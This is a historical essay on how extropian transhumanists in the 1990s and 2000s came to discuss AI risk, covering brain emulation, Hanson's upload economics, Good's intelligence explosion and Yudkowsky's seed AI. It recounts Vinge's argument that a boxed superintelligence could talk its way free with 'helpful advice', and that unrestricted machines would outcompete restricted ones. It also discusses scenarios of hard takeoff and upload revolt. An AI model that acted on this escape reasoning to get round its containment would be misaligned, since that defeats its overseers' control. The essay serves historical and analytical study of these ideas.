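# How AI risk thinking began among transhumanists: brain emulation, designed AI and the first organisations

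## Who were the extropians, and why were they discussing superintelligence?

The extropians were a mostly libertarian group of transhumanists, people who hold that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. The group formed in California in the late 1980s around a small magazine, *Extropy*, and later around the Extropy Institute and its e-mail list. Between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, subscribers to that list and a few related ones argued over how the first mind greater than a human one would come about. Some expected a human brain copied onto a computer, while others expected an artificial intelligence (AI) designed from scratch by programmers. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, both took part. A fair number of AI safety researchers' current concerns appear in the old messages, often in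 rough form.

### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

Max More, born Max O'Connor, was a British philosophy student. The Observer (1995) reported that while at Oxford in the mid-1980s he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. He then went to Los Angeles for a doctorate, where he and another graduate student, Tom Bell, who wrote under the name T. O. Morrow, founded the magazine *Extropy*. The title meant the opposite of entropy and stood for their goals, which according to *The Politics of Transhumanism* included longer life, expansion into space and greater human powers over nature. O'Connor took the surname More at about this time to remind himself to keep improving.

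Goertzel (2000) reports in *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine's first print run, in 1988, was fifty copies, and that it had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who knew some of the extropians and disliked much of their politics, so his essay is a useful check on the group's own publicity. The Institute dates from 1990, according to the Munk Debates speaker biography *Max More*, and the mailing list from 1991. Conferences began in 1994. Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research, gave the keynote at the second conference, in June 1995.

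Superintelligence was only one of the extropians' many interests. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), a notice to subscribers, listed the Institute's goals as extending life, augmenting intelligence, improving rational thinking, fine-tuning psychology, moving off-planet and, after all these, developing AI. It also listed the magazine's subjects, which ranged from smart drugs and artificial wombs to competing private currencies and how to abolish income tax.

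The nearest thing the extropians had to a creed was *The Extropian Principles*, which More revised several times. More (1996) listed five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. By spontaneous order he meant markets and voluntary arrangements, which he preferred to central planning in almost everything. Goertzel thought the group was unique in combining radical technological optimism with libertarian politics, and that seems right, though plenty of people in the 1990s held one of the two views.

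Several of the list's regulars appear often in the arguments about AI. Robin Hanson was an economist who had already worked out in *Extropy* what might happen if uploads came first. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, contributed an article on electronic cash to a 1993 issue whose contents appear in Neural's *Extropy n.2*. Anders Sandberg was a Swedish computational neuroscientist, and Eugen Leitl was a chemist in Munich. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, helped start the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky was a self-taught teenager when he joined, and he later set up his own list, SL4.

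### The ideas a newcomer needs

Uploading, which researchers now usually call whole brain emulation, means scanning a brain and running a working model of it on a computer. It is attractive because engineers might be able to copy a brain piece by piece without a theory of how it thinks. De novo AI is an artificial mind designed from scratch. Its builders have to work out what intelligence consists of, or find some process that will do so for them, but they don't have to follow the design of the human brain. Intelligence amplification (IA) makes existing people smarter with drugs, implants, software or other means.

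Molecular nanotechnology is a hypothetical manufacturing method in which tiny machines would build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Extropians cared about it partly because it would help with their other goals. For example, the machines could scan a brain in detail and build the computer to run the resulting emulation.

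The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and later events become hard to predict. People on the list used the term more loosely. In the *Principles*, More defined it as change so rapid that nobody could foresee life beyond it, and he did not mention superhuman minds. He attributed the expectation only to "some of us".

### Moravec: machines first, then people catching up

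More's reading list for newcomers included *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec's article *After Life* (1989) condensed the book's argument, which begins with a calculation.

The retina, Moravec reasoned, is the best-understood large piece of the human nervous system, and computer vision programs already did something like its job. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each reporting some ten results a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That makes a billion instructions per second, roughly the power of a Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec took 10,000 as a compromise and arrived at

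$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 \times 10^{4} = 10^{13}$$

instructions per second for a brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer, which had a millionfold gap to close, in forty.

If Moravec's compromise factor was ten times too high or too low, his date would move by less than seven years. An error about how much a single neuron computes could change it much more. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge mentions a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed. If the minority was right, the computers of the time might have fallen short by as much as ten orders of magnitude, which would add decades to the date on Moravec's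 own trend line.

Moravec expected the software to come from robotics. Engineers would give robots the abilities of animals in roughly the order they had evolved, starting with movement and perception, followed by learning from reward and punishment, and then an internal simulator for trying out actions before taking them. He expected makers to combine these robots with conventional AI's reasoning programs by about 2030.

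He asked what would become of people only at this stage. He did not want them to live for aeons while machines explained their discoveries in baby talk. He thought genetic engineering would not help, since neurons switch less than a thousand times a second and protein is a poor material for life away from Earth. A genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Transplanting a brain into a robot body would leave the brain as limited as before, so he concluded that the mind had to leave the brain.

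In the operation Moravec described, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon uses microscopic instruments on its hand to measure the top few millimetres of the exposed brain. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient tests the simulation by repeatedly pressing a button that lets it drive the neighbouring neurons in place of the tissue, and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the layer and starts on the next. When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the simulation to a new body. The person could then think a thousand times faster, make copies and keep a backup. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Brad Leithauser's review for the *New Yorker* (Leithauser, 1989), described gentler versions in the book. In one, a monitor on the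 cable of nerves between the brain's halves learns to imitate its owner and takes over as the brain ages. Leithauser also objected that Moravec had assumed a mind is a kind of machine and made his predictions without addressing the largest controversy in the field.

The surgeon in this story is a highly skilled robot, so advanced machines exist before anybody uploads. Moravec explained his motive in another essay, *Dualism Through Reductionism*, where he offers mind transfer as an answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake people in every area. *Mind Children* therefore gave the extropians two ways to a greater-than-human mind, but they had to ask for themselves which should come first.

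### Vinge: four routes, none of them obviously safe

Vinge had first written about the Singularity in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The version that people quoted came ten years later, in a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways science might produce greater-than-human intelligence: computers might "wake up"; large networks might do so together with their users; interfaces between people and computers might become so close that one could fairly call the users superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

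Uploading is not on that list, which is surprising because the essay cites *Mind Children*. Vinge may have left it out partly because he distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, while a strongly superhuman mind is qualitatively better. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind run for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. By this test, an unaltered upload is only weakly superhuman, however fast it runs.

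Vinge thought even weak superhumanity was enough to cause trouble. Drexler had argued that physical barriers or built-in rules would let people examine the results of superhuman machines safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely think of "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He also argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the unrestricted one. He thought a ban would fail for the same reason. Every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

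The argument from competition is stronger than the argument from the prisoner's escape. The escape argument assumes that a machine would want to get out, and Vinge did not explain why it would. The competition argument relies only on assumptions about the people building the machine.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be the safer path. He thought it would be easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human. By the end of the essay he was no longer confident that it would be safer. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would make a sinister elite, and Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness. He suggested that a mind built from scratch might be far gentler than one that had grown up around "fang and talon". This challenged the assumption that a mind which began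 as a person would be safer, and members of the list disputed the point for years.

### Why optimists discussed extinction

None of this fits well with the tone of the *Principles*, in which More attacked environmentalists for hallucinating catastrophe and told his readers to dismiss gloom. He did not discuss human extinction there. The closest he came was to support "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and in the same sentence he promised that extropians would not stifle progress.

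The extropians first met the worry in books they admired, beginning with Drexler's. A machine that can build anything from atoms can also copy itself, and Drexler asked his readers to suppose that each copy takes a thousand seconds. Ten hours allow thirty-six doublings, so one machine becomes more than 68 billion. Within two days, if the raw material held out, the copies would outweigh the Earth. Drexler thought that people could prevent such accidents and wrote at length about how, but he acknowledged that a single failure might be final. The machines would not have to be intelligent or hostile. Anyone who believed in the technology, as the extropians did, could see the danger. According to the index in Reboil's *Extropy*, the second issue of *Extropy* already carried a column called "Nanotechnology News" and a review of *Mind Children*, both written by More under his old name.

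Both the hope and the fear depended on believing that technologies such as nanotechnology were possible. More's optimism was also conditional. He contrasted it with faith, by which he meant expecting God, the state or extraterrestrials to put things right. A dynamic optimist had to take charge and make the future go well, which implied that it could go badly. People who planned to be alive in a thousand years also had more to lose personally from a catastrophe in the next fifty, and More argued that longer lives would make people less reckless.

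The extropians' politics limited how they could respond. Max More rejected the state's claim to judge the safety of people's experiments on themselves, and Vinge had argued that bans would fail. Anyone who accepted both views would rule out a general ban. They could still try to influence the order in which technologies arrived and who got them first, and much of the list's later argument about AI was about those two questions.

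Many extropians were slower to see superintelligence as a threat because they hoped to become superintelligent themselves. Some did not consider the replacement of humanity a loss. Goertzel quotes a 1993 exchange in which the writer Mark Dery asked Moravec about the social effects of his robots. Moravec answered that such effects were largely beside the point, since humanity would drop away "like the second stage of a rocket". Goertzel allows that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and contrasts the remark with More's picture of a benevolent posthuman, but the two views did conflict. Leithauser had written in his review that on the day humans make themselves immortal, they may also make themselves extinct. Whether a world full of uploads or of Moravec's robots would be a disaster or a success depended on what one wanted to survive. By the early 2000s, Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist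 FAQ* included a question on the risks of biotechnology, nanotechnology, machine intelligence and neurotechnology.

### What survives of the list

It is hard to establish how early, and how widely, ordinary subscribers shared these fears, because the first years of the list are missing from the public record. When Leitl asked in August 1996 whether an archive existed, More (1996) replied, in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, that there was none for the first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks before. In 1999 Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999) answered in *Re: Nextropians* that he had kept practically all of the list himself since "1991 or 1992". His two replies are consistent if the first referred only to a public archive. More had invited people to add their old posts to the new archive if anyone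 they quoted consented, though he expected most to find this too much trouble.

The public archive opens in July 1996, three years after Vinge's talk. The magazine's seventeen issues fill part of the gap, but editors choose and polish what they print, and a magazine preserves few of the objections that readers raised along the way. Some of the dates on the later messages are unreliable. The index page *Extropians* for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages in one folder, with dates from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' computer clocks were wrong. Replies and quoted text are often better evidence of who said something first than the date at the top of a message.

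A message in the archive is good evidence of how a named person worded an argument, and the thread around it shows who objected. But the archive is a poor guide to what extropians in general believed, because most readers of any list never write, a few people write constantly, and people who meet at conferences settle some of their disagreements there. There were also other lists. In an August 1996 message, *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, More was already defending the Extropians list against a rival Transhuman list, which he thought had more nasty fights.

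People also tried out opinions and took them back. In October 1997 Bostrom wrote that extropians differed from other transhumanists in holding that "something like anarcho-capitalism is a good thing". More objected that the *Principles* had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. Within days, in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) agreed with him, called his own four lines confused and apologised. His first message would therefore mislead a historian who read it alone. Still, his mistake was about how extropianism was defined, not about what most extropians believed. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* refers to the "libertarian orientation of most extropians", and Goertzel, a critic of that politics, described the membership in the same way.

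## What did people expect if brain emulation came first?

In Moravec's story, intelligent robots existed before anybody uploaded. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) asked what would happen if engineers instead learned to copy a human brain before anyone knew how to design a mind. He expected the world as a whole to become much richer, but wages to collapse because copies of people would be cheap.

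Hanson started from the idea that AI might be very hard. He had spent nine years in AI research, and he admitted that many others in the field disagreed. If he was right, computers would match the brain's raw power before programmers knew how to write a mind for them. Until they did, human labour would remain valuable. Someone who owned a hundred loyal, human-level AIs would hardly need to work, but without such AIs even very rich people would keep working, and most wealth would still consist of people's ability to work. The first uploads would therefore arrive when workers were in high demand.

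### Copying a brain without understanding it

To make an upload, researchers first need a model of how each kind of small brain unit changes state when its neighbours act on it. The units might be synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), whole cells or clusters of cells. Researchers then take a particular person's brain apart and record every unit, its current state and its connections. They run all the unit models together on a computer. If each model is good enough, the simulation should respond to the world as the original brain did.

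Hanson compared brain emulation to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works if he understands the language it was written in. In the brain, the behaviour of the small units corresponds to the language. Researchers could copy a lawyer's brain correctly without knowing which features of it make her good at law.

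The weak point is the phrase "good enough". Hanson argued that an adequate model must exist because physics is local and brains are stable against small disturbances. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had made a similar case in *Extropy* the year before (Merkle 1993). He conceded that any model of a brain would eventually drift from the original, but people remain themselves after a beer or a night's sleep, and he saw little reason to worry about errors smaller than those changes. This is a reasonable standard for a finished upload, but it leaves open how much detail a model needs to meet it. Hanson expected that models which missed something important, such as the hormones that regulate emotion, would probably go mad or try to kill themselves. He did not discuss whether anyone should run such experiments.

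### Merkle's estimate

Hanson referred readers to a technical report on scanning that Merkle had written at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Merkle (1989), in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, asked what it would cost to map every connection in a human brain with improved versions of existing equipment. He deliberately left out nanotechnology and other possible breakthroughs.

Merkle proposed cutting the brain into about 70,000 slices, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and passing them through 1,000 electron microscopes over three years. The microscopes would image each slice from about 300 angles so that computers could reconstruct its interior, much as a hospital scanner does with a patient. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 1,000 angstroms across, and Merkle wanted to resolve details a tenth of that size, which would divide the brain into about $1.3 \times 10^{21}$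 volume elements.

The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars, but computing was the main obstacle. Merkle allowed 10,000 operations for each volume element, which at the prices of the time came to $340 billion. He assumed that the cost of computing would fall a hundredfold every decade, to $3.4 billion after ten years and $34 million after twenty. He concluded that the whole project would cost less than a billion dollars "within one to two decades", or between 1999 and 2009. By his own figures, 1999 is too early, because computing alone would still cost more than a billion. The total falls below a billion around 2004.

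Merkle listed twenty assumptions in an appendix. Some concerned engineering that nobody had yet had a reason to attempt, such as cutting slices ten times wider than the largest then made. The lack of software was a more serious problem. No program had ever traced nerve cells through a block of tissue without human help. Biologists had mapped only one complete nervous system, the 338 cells of a nematode worm, and the work was very tedious. Merkle reasoned that a computer must eventually be able to do what a researcher's eye can do, but he admitted that he could not tell from this whether "eventually" meant years or centuries. He was optimistic because of recent progress in image analysis.

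Even if every assumption held, the result would be a wiring diagram with roughly 100 bits of description for each synapse. Hanson's recipe also requires a working model of every unit, and Merkle acknowledged that he was treating function "all too briefly". He hoped that chemical stains would reveal much of it. His date was therefore for the wiring diagram, and an upload might come much later. Yudkowsky brought the date into the 1999 debate over uploading and AI, and a 2008 roadmap to brain emulation covered the requirements in far more detail.

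In his *Extropy* article, Merkle estimated the computer that an upload would need. One of his methods used the brain's energy supply. He took about 10 watts as the power available for useful computation and calculated that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre costs $3.2 \times 10^{-12}$ joules. A signal passes roughly one synapse per millimetre, so the brain can perform at most

$$\frac{10}{3.2 \times 10^{-12}} \approx 3 \times 10^{12}$$

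synapse operations per second. Counting synapses and multiplying by their average rate of firing gave him $10^{16}$, over three thousand times as many. He thought the truth lay towards the low end but planned for the high one. His estimates of memory were even further apart. A record of every atom would take $10^{28}$ bits, while experiments on how much people actually remember suggested that a lifetime's memories fit into about $10^{9}$. He settled on $10^{18}$ and expected a computer of the required size to fit into a cubic centimetre early in the twenty-first century.

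### What cheap copying does to wages

An upload's owner can save it like any other file and start a second copy from the saved state. Most of Hanson's predictions follow from this. Human parents need about twenty years to raise an adult worker, whereas a copied upload is ready at once and already has a profession. The upload population could grow as fast as factories could build computers and somebody could pay for them.

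Hanson's example is an upload who practises contract law and has no particular feelings about having copies of herself around. An investor offers to pay for one. The copy would start with no possessions and would owe the price of its own hardware, so she asks herself whether its life would still be worth living. In symbols (which are not Hanson's), let $w$ be the yearly wage of a contract lawyer, $m$ the lowest income on which she would want to exist, and $d$ the yearly payment on the loan. She agrees as long as

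$$w > m + d.$$

Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes $w$ down. She can keep agreeing to be copied until the two sides are equal. Even if nearly all other uploads find the idea repellent, a few willing ones can fill the profession, so most contract lawyers might be copies of one woman.

Uploads would take time to replace human workers, because they would have to learn each job and the first ones would lack good bodies. Hanson thought janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers.

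An example with invented numbers shows how wages can collapse while output soars. In a note, Hanson suggested treating output as a product of powers of labour and capital. Suppose that output is proportional to the square root of each, and that capital stays fixed. Half of all income goes to workers and half to owners. A hundred people produce $10 million a year, so each earns $50,000. An upload can do the same work, and $5,000 a year covers its electricity, its hardware loan and whatever else it needs to find life worthwhile. Copying continues until the wage falls to $5,000, at which point there are 10,000 workers.

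| | Before uploads | After copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 humans | 100 humans, 9,900 uploads |
| Total output per year | $10 million | $100 million |
| Wage | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Income of a human who owns an equal share of the capital | $100,000 | $505,000 |
| Income of a human who owns nothing | $50,000 | $5,000 |

After the uploads' own costs, about $50 million a year is left for the hundred humans, five times what they had before. A person with an average holding of capital can stop working and still have five times their earlier income. A person with no capital loses nine-tenths of their income and may not be able to feed themselves, because a human body costs more to keep than an upload does. Anyone who drew more than $5,000 a year from capital beforehand, a tenth of the average, ends up with a higher income. If the owners also built more factories, wages would take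 longer to fall, and there would be more uploads by the time they fell.

The uploads are harder to classify. Each copy is poor, but by assumption it prefers its life to not existing. Hanson compared the original's choice to that of parents who accept a lower standard of living to have children.

Hanson believed the gains would be large enough to make almost everybody better off. He advised people alive before the transition to diversify by buying shares and property and finding a way to sell part of their future wages. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and compensate the losers, since a ban would only move the technology to another country or underground. This part of the argument is less convincing, because he doubted that governments would identify the losers correctly, and people with no savings, who are most at risk, are also least able to follow his advice.

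### Which uploads would multiply?

Most people would refuse to work for subsistence wages, but Hanson thought this would not keep wages above that level, because those who refused would make few copies of themselves. Human values had evolved too slowly in recent centuries to keep up with economic growth. But uploads pass their values on to their copies almost perfectly and can reproduce as fast as money allows, so natural selection would catch up with social change. Capable people who value life even when it is hard would soon dominate among uploads. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

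In the long run he expected selection to favour whatever traits earned a lineage the most money to spend on further copies. Lineages that copied themselves wildly for the sake of it would become poor and decline. Selection would also weed out any pleasure that did not earn back its cost. Uploads would come to see the deletion of a recent copy much like forgetting a party after drinking too much. They would rarely have children, who take decades to train and would seldom be worth the expense.

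The wage argument depends only on a few willing uploads and a free market. The argument about values is less certain because it also depends on competition continuing unchecked through many rounds of copying. It still gave optimists a new kind of worry, that people could lose much of what they care about through a long series of voluntary transactions, without any accident or malice.

### Hughes's charge and Hanson's reply

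James Hughes, a bioethicist on the left of the transhumanist movement, thought Hanson welcomed this future. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, Hughes (2002) had already complained that libertarian transhumanists took little interest in solidarity between enhanced and ordinary people. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he used Hanson as an example, writing that in this future a few successful uploads would rule over masses of others on subsistence wages, and that Hanson dismissed redistribution. He called the result a "dismal, elitist utopia".

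Hanson found the passage in March 2006 and answered it on the World Transhumanist Association's mailing list. Hanson and Hughes (2006) collects the two men's messages, with closing remarks from each. Hanson said that he had written nothing about a ruling elite and had proposed a tax himself. He described the essay as mainly a forecast. He had written it in his first year of graduate study in economics, and had followed the economist's habit of first working out a case with little regulation. He also denied being a libertarian.

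Hanson's 1994 essay supports him on the ruling class. Its "few highly-copied uploads" are the people whose copies fill the jobs, and each copy is poor. But he overstated his defence when he said he had not discussed inequality among uploads at all. He had written that strong social hierarchies might develop and that some uploads might seem like "gods" to others. Hughes was also right that the essay is more than a forecast. In it, Hanson called the scenario exciting, advised readers to prepare society to accept uploads, and encouraged engineers to speed up the technology. He recommended the tax only as better than a ban.

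People also disagreed about what anyone could do. Hughes wanted redistribution, and Hanson asked who would pay whom. Individual uploads are the poorest people in the scenario, so taxing them to benefit humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. But a family of a million copies may be very wealthy as a whole. Hughes answered, "Rich to Poor will do nicely thank you", though he later conceded that the question of families was serious.

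Hughes also proposed minimum wages and limits on copying. Hanson replied with an example in which an upload costs $1 a year to run and the law sets its wage at $100. A businessman who obeys the law pays $1 million a year for 10,000 workers. If he secretly makes 10,000 copies of himself instead, he pays $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and none of the copies will report him. To prevent this, Hanson said, inspectors might have to check every computer worldwide that could run an upload efficiently. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance. He thought cheaper surveillance might make enforcement affordable and wanted the public to decide whether it was worth the loss of liberty.

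The dispute rested on an ethical question. Hughes held that people who do not yet exist have no rights, so limits on copying do not wrong anyone. Hanson thought that creating lives worth living is good, and that preventing vast numbers of them counts against a policy of high wages. Someone who agrees with Hughes can regard the low-wage world as a disaster to avoid, but someone who agrees with Hanson will find it hard to condemn. By the end, Hughes accepted that Hanson's main aim had been academic, but he still doubted that the essay was neutral.

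### The dangers Hanson saw and the ones he left aside

Hanson saw dangers in uploading. He thought pirates might steal a copy of somebody and torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves, so he expected uploads to be almost paranoid about security. He also worried that a sudden transition could upset the military balance, which was one of his reasons for opposing any delay to uploading. If politicians held it back, computers would keep improving in the meantime, so the first uploads would be cheaper and faster, and the first few people to upload would have a greater advantage over the rest. Writers on AI later called the same problem a hardware overhang.

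Hanson was much less worried about a revolt. He wrote that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and know that some other group might be next. Because violence is more common between groups that live apart, he wanted uploads to live, trade and borrow among ordinary people, and he warned against treating them as property. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because short people are strangers to one another and would find a conspiracy hard to organise, whereas Hanson expected some families of copies to be extremely loyal. After many rounds of selection, uploads might also no longer share the feelings that make people spare their neighbours.

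In the 2006 exchange, Hughes called the scenario a version of runaway AI, with "individual viral egos" in place of one machine, and classed both as existential risks. He recommended Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, an early work on existential risk that draws on Hanson's economics and, as Hughes noted, cites him throughout. In it, Bostrom considered a world where beings who had given up everything that makes life enjoyable outcompeted the rest, and suggested that only a single power able to restrain competition everywhere might prevent this.

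Hanson wrote very little about designed AI, and two of his nineteen notes deal with its dangers. In one he said that the case for integrating uploads also applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. In the other he said that the same investments would protect people if AI came first. He did not ask what a mind not derived from a human one would want, or whether it would have any use for neighbours and trading partners.

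Hanson also left out minds that improve themselves. His uploads stay recognisably human because nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it. He expected that period to end when somebody learned enough to do so, or when human-level AI arrived, and he found it particularly hard to predict what would follow. The period might be quite short in calendar time. Hanson calculated that an upload in a body seven millimetres tall could think about 260 times faster than a human. If a few thousand copies of a good AI researcher ran at that speed, each would do about 260 years of work in a calendar year.

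## How was a designed AI expected to improve itself, and how fast?

A designed AI might be much easier to improve than Hanson's uploads, because its builders would have written it as a program, and programs can read and change other programs and themselves. The argument that this would matter enormously predates the extropians. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked as a statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent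 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Despite this condition, Good favoured building such a machine early, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so. Much of the paper concerns how groups of brain cells might store memories and meanings, because Good thought designers would have to understand human thought first.

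The first step of Good's argument follows from the definition, but the explosion does not. Each new machine might be only slightly better than the last, or might take much longer to design, and even an endless series of improvements can add up to a modest total. He gave no estimate of how large the improvements would be or how quickly they would come. The extropians spent much of September 1998 arguing about both.

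### Computers that design faster computers

Yudkowsky's first version of the argument, in November 1996, was about speed. Computing power doubled about every two years. Suppose that the researchers responsible were themselves computers, running on the newest hardware. They would still need two years of their own thinking time for each doubling, but after every doubling they would think twice as fast. The first would take two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, so that the total time for infinitely many doublings is

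$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

Yudkowsky called this "recursive Moore's Law", after the observation that chips improve at a steady exponential rate. Hanson replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Leitl denied even the ordinary doubling. He said that memory was hardly getting faster and that progress would come in jumps separated by long waits. Later on the day of Leitl's message, Yudkowsky (1996) used *Sites* to announce an essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, which contained the same calculation. He wanted it to convince readers that they could not comprehend minds smarter than their own and should get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

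Hanson returned to the calculation two years later, during a discussion of Vinge's ideas on the Extropians list. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen of the posts. Hanson saw two ways to read the argument. If the rate of progress depends on all human thinking, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but it had tripled since 1930 and hardware doubling times had not shortened to match. If the rate depends on the thinking done in hardware research, doubling the number of researchers should halve the doubling time. Hanson doubted that anyone expected this, but he had no figures on research staff and asked whether anyone else did.

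Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next. *Staring into the Singularity* had treated the two-year doubling as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds", with intelligent computers adding their help only later. Sullivan doubted that engineers could have built current chips without the earlier ones, so the feedback was already part of the trend, and the trend was only exponential. He could see computers supplying the ideas as well in the next step, but not why that should make progress explosive.

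Yudkowsky gave up the calculation as a forecast. He replied that he had meant it to illustrate positive feedback, and that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought. A day earlier he had called the argument from Moore's Law "specious" unless a researcher could say exactly how to reach a given level of performance. By then he was relying on an argument about software instead.

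### What a seed AI inspects and changes

A seed AI is a program built to understand and improve its own design, then repeat the process with the improved version. Unlike Good's machine, it can begin well below human ability. Yudkowsky described one in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (1998), which he put online half finished during the same discussion. The paper began as a reply to Max More, who accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that drastically superhuman AI would follow at once. Yudkowsky started to list every property of a self-improving program that bore on this objection, and realised that the list should be a separate document.

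Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, explained self-improvement with three quantities. Power is the program's raw computing capacity, efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power, and intelligence depends on the other two. A more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency. This makes it more intelligent on the same hardware, so it can look for improvements it would previously have missed. Later it might also increase its power by designing better hardware.

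An ordinary optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine code, shows why such a loop might stop almost immediately. If a programmer runs the compiler on its own source code, the result is a compiler that runs faster but is no better at finding improvements. It applies the same optimisations as before, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

Yudkowsky's program would have to get past this by understanding what its own parts were for and how they worked together. It could then invent new abilities instead of only speeding up the old ones. He proposed giving it modules for particular domains, which he called "domdules", and took the neuroscientist David Marr's model of vision as a precedent. Marr had described how the visual system turns a flat image into a three-dimensional scene through a series of intermediate descriptions. In a message of June 1999,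 Yudkowsky wrote that AI needed the equivalent for code. Such a module would presumably let the AI perceive the structure of a program the way people see objects rather than patches of light.

Yudkowsky thought that architecture would be the main bottleneck, and that a program that got through it would "go all the way". He called the threshold the "Transcend Point", a term Hanson quoted. At that point, each gain in intelligence raises efficiency enough to produce a further gain at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. When Yudkowsky revised the document in 2000, the announcement *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published* still defined a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code.

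### When do the gains run out?

A toy model, the writer's own and not one that anybody on the list used, isolates the step in dispute. A program starts with an ability of 100, and its first round of self-improvement adds 10. Each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds its ability is

$$100 + 10\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{\,n-1}).$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 120. For any $r$ below 1, the total's limit is $100 + 10/(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1.1, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

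| $r$ | After 3 rounds | After 10 | After 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 117.5 | 120.0 | 120 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 127.1 | 165.1 | 199 | 200 |
| 1.0 | 130.0 | 200.0 | 600 | none |
| 1.1 | 133.1 | 259.4 | 11,739 | none |

The compiler has an $r$ of zero. Yudkowsky's Transcend Point is roughly the moment when $r$ reaches 1. After three rounds, an observer would have trouble telling the program that will stop at 200 from the one that will never stop, because their scores differ by less than 5 per cent.

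The model doesn't specify how long each round takes, and a hard takeoff, a rise to far greater than human intelligence that is too fast for people to respond to, also requires short rounds. Suppose the first round takes a day. If $r$ is 1.1 but each round takes twice as long as the last because the remaining problems are harder, twenty rounds take almost 2,900 years. If $r$ is 0.5 and each round takes half as long as the last, the program finishes infinitely many rounds in two days but still stops at 120.

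$r$ can also change over time. Yudkowsky expected a series of "snaps and bottlenecks". In the model, $r$ would stay below 1 for a long time, while human programmers did most of the work, and then jump above 1 when the program understood its own architecture. He argued that steady progress was unlikely because each increment either sustains the reaction or doesn't. In the table, only values of $r$ close to 1 produce a long, even climb, which gives his argument some support. But Hanson thought he knew of a force that would push $r$ towards 1 or below it, in which case one should expect a steady climb or a halt.

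### What Hanson thought history showed

Hanson accepted that a smarter mind is better at making any particular improvement. But he argued that people try the easy, valuable improvements first, which leaves the harder ones, and that in the past this had counteracted the benefit of being smarter. He added that a whole economy improves together and no creature improves alone. He also thought that large, easy gains were very rare, and that most growth came from accumulating small ones. He therefore doubted that an isolated program would find a long run of easy gains when nothing else had.

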